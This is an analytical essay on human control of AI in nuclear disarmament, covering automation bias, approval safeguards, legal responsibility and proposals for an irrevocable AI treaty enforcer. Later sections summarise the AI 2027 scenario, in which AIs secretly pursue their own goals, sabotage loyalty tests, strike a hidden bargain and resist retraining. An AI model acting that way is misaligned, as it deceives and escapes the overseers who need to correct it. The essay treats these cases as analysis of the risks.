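Requiring a person to approve each destruction may not prevent mistakes, because people often accept what a computer recommends. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, describes automation bias as the tendency of stressed decision-makers to trust advanced computers over their own judgement.

In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention a problem, those volunteers missed it more often than people who had no aid. They also followed the aid's wrong advice when reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

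People may have behaved similarly under the greater pressure of military targeting. Ford cites reports that Israeli officers sometimes acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI program that generated targets for air strikes in Gaza. He also cites a claim that an operator of the American system Project Maven could approve 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. That would leave 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. Ford says he cannot judge from outside whether these worries are justified.

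An official in a dismantlement plant would have far more time. Even at 1,000 warheads a year, the plant would handle about four each working day, which leaves two hours for each. The greater danger is that the official gets bored and approves everything without looking. If the machine is right 999 times in 1,000, the official will be too, and nobody will notice the habit until the machine makes a mistake. Managers could insert test cases with known errors, as airports do when they add images of guns to luggage scans. They would have to be certain that no test case ever reached the cutting machine.

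False alarms in nuclear warning systems show that people can catch a machine's mistake when they can check other sensors or know what a real attack should look like. On 9 November 1979, a training scenario got into the live computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, and the screens showed a large Soviet attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites directly and found nothing. In June 1980, a faulty chip made American displays show changing numbers of incoming missiles, which made no sense as an attack. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more than five. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches.

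In all three cases the officers could check the warning against another sensor or their own idea of what an attack would look like. An official who sees only a green light from an information barrier has much less to check it against.

These are also all alarms that people caught, so they don't show how often people would catch a false one. But the warning officers had only minutes to decide, because missiles might already have been in the air, while nothing forces a decision that quickly at a dismantlement plant.

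### People make mistakes too

Ford responds to worries about AI advice by arguing that a tool's value compared with human judgment matters more than its absolute value, because people make errors through fatigue, stress and emotion. His main example is a president who has a few minutes to respond to a reported nuclear attack and no time to consult experts. The argument is weaker for a dismantlement plant, where experts are available and the decision can wait a week.

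People sometimes lose track of nuclear warheads. In August 2007 an American crew in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a bomber without realising that they carried nuclear warheads. The bomber flew them to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed. A scanner that blocked a missile's release until its number matched the order would probably have prevented this.

Such a scanner needs no AI, and it could stop a step but not start one. Horowitz and colleagues note that automation with fixed rules already works in airliners and nuclear power stations, and that it does well in predictable settings but often fails in new ones. In 2019 they thought machine learning was too immature to use in nuclear operations without human control. Models have improved greatly since then, but it still makes sense to let machines block destruction long before letting them order it.

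The other reply is that delay leaves weapons in place, where someone might steal or use them. The decision rule already allows for this danger. If the danger rises until a wrong destruction is only nine times as bad as a delay, the threshold falls from 98 to 90 percent.

But human approval need not delay a programme much. Suppose a plant destroys 20 warheads a week and officials take a week to review each one. They can review the next 20 while the plant destroys the 20 they have already approved, so the programme ends one week later than it would without review.

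### Five safeguards and their weaknesses

Under two-key approval, the cutting machine starts only if the host and the inspector both authorise it. Suppose each would miss one in ten of the machine's mistakes. If they judge independently, both will miss only one in 100. If they look at the same faulty display, they may miss the same mistakes, and the second key adds almost nothing. It would be better to show them different evidence, such as the seal records to one and the radiation result to the other. Two keys also give each side a veto, which a state could use to stall.

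A waiting period between approval and destruction leaves time for another measurement or a late tip from an intelligence agency. But someone has to guard the warhead in the meantime, and every extra day is another chance to swap it. In a crisis, the host country might take it back.

Early mistakes are easy to correct if the reversible steps come first. The host could remove a warhead's batteries, lock it and store it away from its missile for some months before anyone cut into it. But a host that wants to cheat can reverse those steps just as easily.

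Small batches limit the damage a fault can do before anyone notices it, but they can also be too small to reveal the fault. If a fault affects one item in 100, a batch of 50 has a 60 percent chance of containing no affected items. That chance falls to 5 percent only after 300 items, so inspectors should keep analysing the results of all batches together.

An independent measurement uses equipment that shares as little as possible with the first machine. Each side has to check the second device as thoroughly as the first, and every additional reading may reveal a little more about the warhead. An independent measurement is still probably the most valuable of the five, because the other four mostly give people time or authority, or make the problem smaller, which doesn't help much if their only evidence is wrong.

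For nuclear launch systems, Kimball also suggests keeping AI that assists early warning physically disconnected from launch authority. A dismantlement plant could likewise disconnect the software that identifies warheads from the cutting machine and have a person carry each authorisation between them. This would stop a hacker who controlled only the software, but a tired official could still copy out whatever the software recommended.

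### Who is legally responsible?

A government could not escape responsibility by blaming the machine. Under the general rules the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own agencies and must make good the harm they cause. The host would normally be responsible if its weapons plant ran the machine, and an inspecting state would be responsible if its robot started a fire.

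Responsibility is harder to divide when several parties contributed to the machine. The host may have owned the cutter, the inspector supplied the software, a private company trained the model, and both governments approved it. Bolat and Saimova find that existing law gives little explicit guidance on who is responsible when an autonomous system malfunctions or has a built-in bias. They conclude that future agreements need clear rules on this.

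Compensation would be a problem even if everyone agreed who was at fault. Money does not replace a lost deterrent, and few governments would want to pay a rival to build new warheads. A treaty could settle the remedy in advance. For instance, if a machine wrongly destroyed five of one side's warheads, the other side could destroy five more warheads of the same kind than it had planned to.

A machine may also harm a state by wrongly reporting that it has cheated. Bolat and Saimova point out that verification findings can lead to sanctions, prosecutions and lawsuits, so the accused needs a way to challenge the findings. None of the court decisions they examined concerns autonomous verification of disarmament. One of the closer ones is *State v. Loomis*, in which an American defendant objected to a secret algorithm that rated his risk of reoffending. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court ruled that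 judges could consider such scores, with warnings about their limits, but could not let them determine the sentence. Under a disarmament treaty, a machine's finding could likewise count as one piece of evidence among several.

Bolat and Saimova would require human officials to set the machine's task, area and rules, and to be able to override or abort its actions. An official would also have to sign off on any finding before it counted as evidence or triggered enforcement. This at least makes a named person responsible for the decision, but if secrecy rules keep that person from seeing the data, they will take the blame for a decision they could not check.

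### What governments have said about human control

In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Ford calls the subject "low-hanging fruit", because few leaders would want to give a computer that decision anyway.

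The statement covers the use of nuclear weapons but not their destruction. The same is true of the human-control clause in the Rome Declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), which Nobel laureates and other experts adopted in July 2026. The declaration says that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and it calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. A separate part calls for the verifiable and irreversible elimination of nuclear weapons but doesn't discuss whether machines might carry it out.

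More than 200 people attended the conference, according to Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026). They could not bind any government. Clarke quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, who called the declaration a useful starting point but said governments still had to turn its principles into rules. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball similarly complains that the idea of keeping a "human in the loop" has no agreed definition and no mechanism to hold anyone to it.

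After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's state news agency reported only that Xi had said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Destroying part of a country's arsenal could well count as a major military action. But Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

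The case for human control differs somewhat between disarmament and launch, because a mistaken launch could kill millions of people within the hour, while a state that destroyed a weapon by mistake would normally lose only that weapon. A treaty could still extend the 2024 wording to decisions to destroy nuclear weapons. Its negotiators would have to decide whether a person must approve the destruction of each warhead, each batch or only the programme as a whole.

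## Should an AI be given the power to enforce disarmament?

Requiring a person to approve the destruction of each weapon keeps people in charge of the machine, but it also lets a government that regrets the treaty refuse to approve anything. The most ambitious proposals remove that option by having an advanced AI judge whether states have complied and act against any that have not, without waiting for permission. No government appears to have proposed this for nuclear weapons, and no existing AI could do it.

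The 1951 film *The Day the Earth Stood Still* depicts this idea. Klaatu, a visitor from space, explains that his people and their neighbours have built robots that patrol their planets and automatically attack any aggressor. Nobody can take this power back from the robots, and the planets now live without armies. Klaatu warns that if people on Earth carry their violence into space, their planet will be reduced to a cinder. The other planets had agreed to be policed by the robots, but Earth had not. Similarly, an AI that enforces a treaty on the states that signed it is easier to defend than one that disarms states against their will.

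### From missile shields to a treaty AI

The engineer Eric Drexler, in *Engines of Creation* (1986), described a narrow kind of automatic defence that he called an active shield. One example was a system in space that would fire only at a mass launch of missiles, whichever side launched them. No general could command it from day to day, and neither side could use it to attack or blockade the other. Such a shield could stop missiles that inspectors had never found, but it would not take away anyone's weapons or stop a bomb carried in a lorry.

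In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They suggest that states with different values could jointly design an AI to pursue a compromise between them, then give it military power to enforce that compromise. They think such a system could preserve a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, among other goals. They call joint enforcement speculative, and their report is mainly about whether very stable institutions are feasible, not whether anyone is likely to build them. *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions*, a 2009 paper by Carl Shulman, discusses arms control for AI itself.

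The most detailed account of a treaty AI is fictional. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in 2025, describes the United States and China building robot armies with the help of rival superintelligent AIs. To end the arms race, the two AIs design a joint successor, Consensus-1. In one of the scenario's two endings, its main purpose is to enforce a treaty, regardless of any later orders or attempts to retrain it. The AIs also design chips that can run only Consensus-1. The two countries replace their old chips with these at the same pace, under international monitoring.

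Consensus-1 would not need a separate army, because it would run much of the infrastructure of both countries. A government that broke the treaty would have to fight part of its own infrastructure as well as its rival's. Suppose each country's infrastructure has a strength of 100, and Consensus-1 already controls 30 percent of it. A country that broke the treaty would control 70 and face 130, the 30 it had lost plus its rival's 100.

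This works less well when the countries are unequal. At one point in the scenario, the American project has five times as much computing power as the Chinese one. If strength were proportional to computing power, the United States would start with 500 units and China with 100. With 30 percent of the chips replaced, an American government that broke the deal would still control 350 units, against 250 for China and the new AI combined. The two sides would not be equal until 40 percent of the chips had been replaced. Until then, China would be no worse off than before the deal, but the new AI could not protect it.

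### Why a state might want an enforcer it cannot recall

A government can sincerely promise to stay disarmed, but it can't control what a later government does. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Finnveden and colleagues cite James Fearon, who in 1995 listed it as one of three reasons why rational opponents might fight even though both would gain from a deal.

Suppose two states each value mutual disarmament at 3 and both staying armed at 1. A state that secretly keeps its weapons while the other disarms gets 4, and the honest state gets 0. Each state then does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

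Suppose that a cheat who is punished also gets 0. If the chance of punishment is *p*, cheating on an honest rival is worth 4 × (1 − *p*) on average, which is less than 3 only if *p* is above 25 percent. Inspectors might have a 50 percent chance of finding the hidden weapons, but other governments might hesitate to punish a powerful state and act on only 40 percent of these findings. The chance of punishment would then be 20 percent, and cheating would still be the better choice. An enforcer that always acted on the inspectors' findings would raise the chance of punishment to 50 percent.

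If inspectors had only a 20 percent chance of finding hidden weapons, even certain punishment would not be enough to deter cheating. An enforcer can remove doubts about whether violations will be punished, but it still needs evidence, and hidden weapons are the hardest part of disarmament to verify.

The argument also assumes that the AI will do what the states agreed. *AI 2027* acknowledges that nobody can build such an AI today, but expects it to be easy once researchers have learned how to give a superintelligent AI the goals they intend, which is most of the difficulty. Even an AI that tried to follow the treaty would have to interpret it. Under the INF Treaty, Russia complained that American armed drones met the definition of a banned cruise missile, and the United States disagreed. An AI that settled such a question by force would be making policy. Finnveden and colleagues reply that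 an AI guarding against weapons of mass destruction does not have to handle every borderline case as its creators would, as long as it stops flagrant uses and rarely interferes with normal life. This reply is more convincing for a ban on using nuclear weapons than for a treaty with hundreds of pages of counting rules.

All the parties would also have to confirm that the AI works as agreed, and no one yet knows how to check a large model that thoroughly. *AI 2027* illustrates the difficulty. American diplomats tell China that its AI is secretly disloyal and offer a set of tests. China has its older models build and run the tests, and the disloyal AI passes. The Americans then suggest that it sabotaged the tests, and the conversation makes no progress.

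Finally, the enforcer has to be strong enough to act. While states still have thousands of warheads, it could hardly overpower a nuclear-armed state without risking nuclear war. Near the end of disarmament, when a cheating state might have ten warheads, a modest force with good missile defences could be enough. An enforcer therefore makes most sense in the last stage, but states would then have the least protection against it.

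### The trouble with an off switch

If any one government can switch off the AI that enforces disarmament, that government can do so just before cheating. Its rivals know this, so they have little reason to disarm. But making the AI impossible to switch off would also prevent people from correcting its mistakes.

Even a small annual risk becomes large over enough years. If an enforcer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of making a disastrous error, the chance of at least one such error is about 2 percent over 20 years, nearly 10 percent over a century, and about 63 percent over a thousand years. Finnveden and colleagues think that institutions run by AGI could last for millions of years. An enforcer that lasted that long would need a far lower annual risk to keep the total risk small.

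They describe several ways to keep an AI's goals from drifting. The institution could store a copy of the original AI and start it fresh for each difficult case. It could also show many copies the same evidence in different orders and let them vote, or have less experienced copies supervise the ones that had learned more. They think such measures would more likely than not be enough, though they can't rule out every source of drift.

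However, these measures would preserve bad rules as reliably as good ones. If negotiators failed to allow for a new technology, each new copy would repeat their mistake. Finnveden and colleagues also note that an institution very worried about drift might avoid new ideas, or even stop technological progress. They suggest it might be better to build institutions that resist all changes except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes. Errors could then be corrected, but a government could also loosen the treaty if it won the vote.

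The two endings of *AI 2027* show how badly an irrevocable enforcer could turn out. In one, the American and Chinese AIs have secretly been pursuing their own goals. The enforcer, Consensus-1, inherits those goals and kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the public treaty hides a private bargain between the AIs. The Chinese public later takes part in a drone-assisted coup that AI systems on both sides had planned for years, and China's own AI sabotages the government's efforts to suppress the protests. A scenario can't show how likely either outcome is, and *AI 2027* doesn't recommend the second ending either. But in both, at least one government agrees to the enforcer without knowing what it will do.

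### A monopoly of force

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world with a single decision-making body at the top. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he considered how a treaty might create one after advanced AI arrives. A world with an enforcer that could disarm any state would be close to a singleton, and whoever controlled the enforcer would have more power than any government has had.

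Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state trying to gain a "strategic monopoly" through AI would invite sabotage by its rivals, possibly ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on its data centres. The rivals would have reason to act if the state lost control of its AI, and also if it kept control, because it could then dominate them.

A peaceful government that built an enforcer alone would face the same suspicion, because a machine that could disarm cheats could also disarm the government's rivals. Suppose a rival puts the harm of being dominated at 100 and the harm of sabotaging the project, including any retaliation, at 10. It would choose sabotage if it thought the chance of domination was above 10 percent. The builder would have to convince it that the chance was lower, without being able to prove how the AI would behave. Hendrycks and colleagues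 add that rivals may be tempted to act while they still can, so the danger of an attack could be greatest just before the enforcer was ready.

They think this threat of sabotage could be stabilising if states managed it carefully, because it would deter anyone from trying for a monopoly. If they are right, no state would get far in building its own enforcer, and states could realistically build one only together.

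Joint construction would remove the simplest reason for an attack, but insiders could still take control of the enforcer. *AI 2027* describes how someone with authority over an AI, such as a company's chief executive, could order it to make its successor secretly loyal to them. An enforcer that lasted for decades would need repairs and new versions, so the treaty would have to control who maintained it as well as who built it.

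States left out of the project would still face a monopoly. If the United States and China built an enforcer together, it might protect each from the other, but India, Pakistan and Russia would see two rivals combining their power. Finnveden and colleagues assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers would agree to set up the institution. They also think getting states to agree would be a significantly larger obstacle than the cost.

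### The Baruch Plan

Governments have discussed disarmament with compulsory enforcement before. On 14 June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all atomic activities that could lead to weapons, and inspect and license the rest. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones.

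An earlier American study, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, had proposed a similar authority but relied mainly on early warning. If a state seized the authority's plants, others would have time to respond before it could build bombs. Baruch added that violators should be certain to be punished, and that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to use its veto to escape punishment.

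Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones before working out the controls. The veto would stay. The Soviet Union had several reasons to distrust Baruch's plan. The United States would keep its bombs until it was satisfied with the controls, foreign inspectors would enter Soviet territory, and countries friendly to Washington would have a majority when the UN judged violations. On 1 July, during the talks, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll. The Soviet Union was also working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949, so it might have refused even a fairer plan. That December the commission approved a version of Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect.

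A jointly built AI could meet some of the Soviet objections. It would not be controlled by a voting majority friendly to one side, and both sides could give up their weapons at the same pace, much as the two countries replace their chips in *AI 2027*. But Baruch's plan also had no good way to punish a great power. Without the veto, the Security Council could have authorised a punishment, but countries with armies would still have had to carry it out, and that could have led to war. An AI would solve this problem only if it had enough force of its own.

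The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran later avoided the veto without creating a new force. If a participating state complained of serious violations, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but could not block the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China refused to recognise them. Although the sanctions returned automatically, their effect still depended on whether governments applied them.

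### Narrower powers and shared switches

An enforcer with less power could do less damage. *Treaty-Following AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes AI agents that follow their government's instructions unless an instruction would break a particular treaty. An agent that managed military transport, for example, might refuse to arrange a lorry to carry an undeclared warhead, but it would not attack anyone or overrule another government.

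The government could still use people, or another AI without the restriction. The method would therefore work best where AI agents already did most of a state's work and rivals could confirm that the agents were following the treaty. The article focuses on treaties about AI and leaves other kinds for future work. It also considers giving such treaties special rules of interpretation and their own arbitration bodies. That would be a better way to settle a dispute like the one over armed drones than letting the AI decide.

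Some recent proposals for controlling AI, rather than nuclear weapons, also try to avoid creating a single unstoppable enforcer. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* describes an international body that would control access to advanced computing. States would keep their own means of stopping dangerous activity, from collective off-switches to intervention by a single state in extreme cases. The aim is to prevent the body or any other actor from gaining tyrannical power.

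The AI Futures Project did not present *AI 2027* as a recommendation, but it does recommend the plan in *AI 2040* (2026). In that plan, the United States and China agree to what Axios' *First look* (2026) calls a "verified slowdown", and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says that the plan keeps the whole process reversible. Consensus-1, by contrast, puts its treaty above any later order. Governments that followed the plan would also have to manage any nuclear disarmament before 2040 without a superintelligent enforcer.

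A treaty could require several states to agree before anyone could stop the enforcer. Suppose five states each hold a key. Each has a 10 percent chance of wanting to stop the enforcer in order to cheat, and an 80 percent chance of agreeing to stop it when it has gone wrong. If the states decide independently, the chances of a stop in each case depend on how many keys are required.

| Keys needed | Chance of a stop for the sake of cheating | Chance of a stop when the enforcer has gone wrong |
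|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | More than 99.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 94% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 33% |

Requiring three keys looks like a good compromise, but states rarely make such decisions independently. Three allies could stop the enforcer together in order to rearm. If the enforcer made an error that favoured three of the five states, those three would have little reason to stop it. The switch would also have to work against an AI strong enough to overpower a state. And if the AI ran factories and power stations, as Consensus-1 does, governments might hesitate to stop it even when they could.

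An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last, but it also means every state knows when the protection will end. A state that could rebuild its arsenal in two years might start preparing two years before the date, and its rivals would expect this. The members would therefore need to decide on renewal well in advance. One precedent is the NPT, which entered into force in 1970 for 25 years, after which its members had to decide how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. An enforcer could likewise start with a short term and narrow powers, and be given longer terms if it worked well. Finnveden and colleagues similarly expect that an institution could begin with enough stability to last a few decades and be made more stable later.

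For now, giving an AI narrow powers is much easier to justify than making it a general enforcer. If a treaty-following agent wrongly refuses an order, people can investigate and do the job themselves. But an armed AI that wrongly concludes a state has cheated may attack that state before anyone investigates.

### Disarming states that have not agreed

Some people would want an AI to disarm states that refused to join a treaty. In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known as a peace campaigner, argued that the United States should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues cite him to show how fear of a rival's growing power can lead people to consider extreme measures.

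An attempt to disarm a nuclear state by force could lead it to use its weapons. Suppose a state has 100 warheads and an AI has an independent 99 percent chance of disabling each one. The AI would have only about a 37 percent chance of disabling them all. It would need to be 99.9 percent reliable with each warhead to raise that chance to 90 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might one day find submarines and mobile launchers or stop the remaining missiles, which would improve these odds. But a state that expected such an attack would have a strong reason to launch its weapons early or hand control of them to a machine.

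States can also agree to a treaty that punishes violations with force. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) discusses such a treaty, under which an international body would monitor a ban on developing superintelligence. Possible responses to a violation include sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure. Members would have accepted those rules in advance, but destroying the data centres or warheads of a state that never joined would be an ordinary attack, whether people or an AI carried it out.

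A state may also withdraw its consent. The NPT lets a member leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. If an AI enforcer respected such a clause, a state could leave and then rearm, but if it ignored the clause, it would eventually disarm a government against its will, perhaps one elected to leave the treaty. Yet the purpose of an irrevocable enforcer is to bind later governments that no longer agree. A longer notice period, perhaps ten years with continued inspections, would let a country change its mind while giving its neighbours time to respond.
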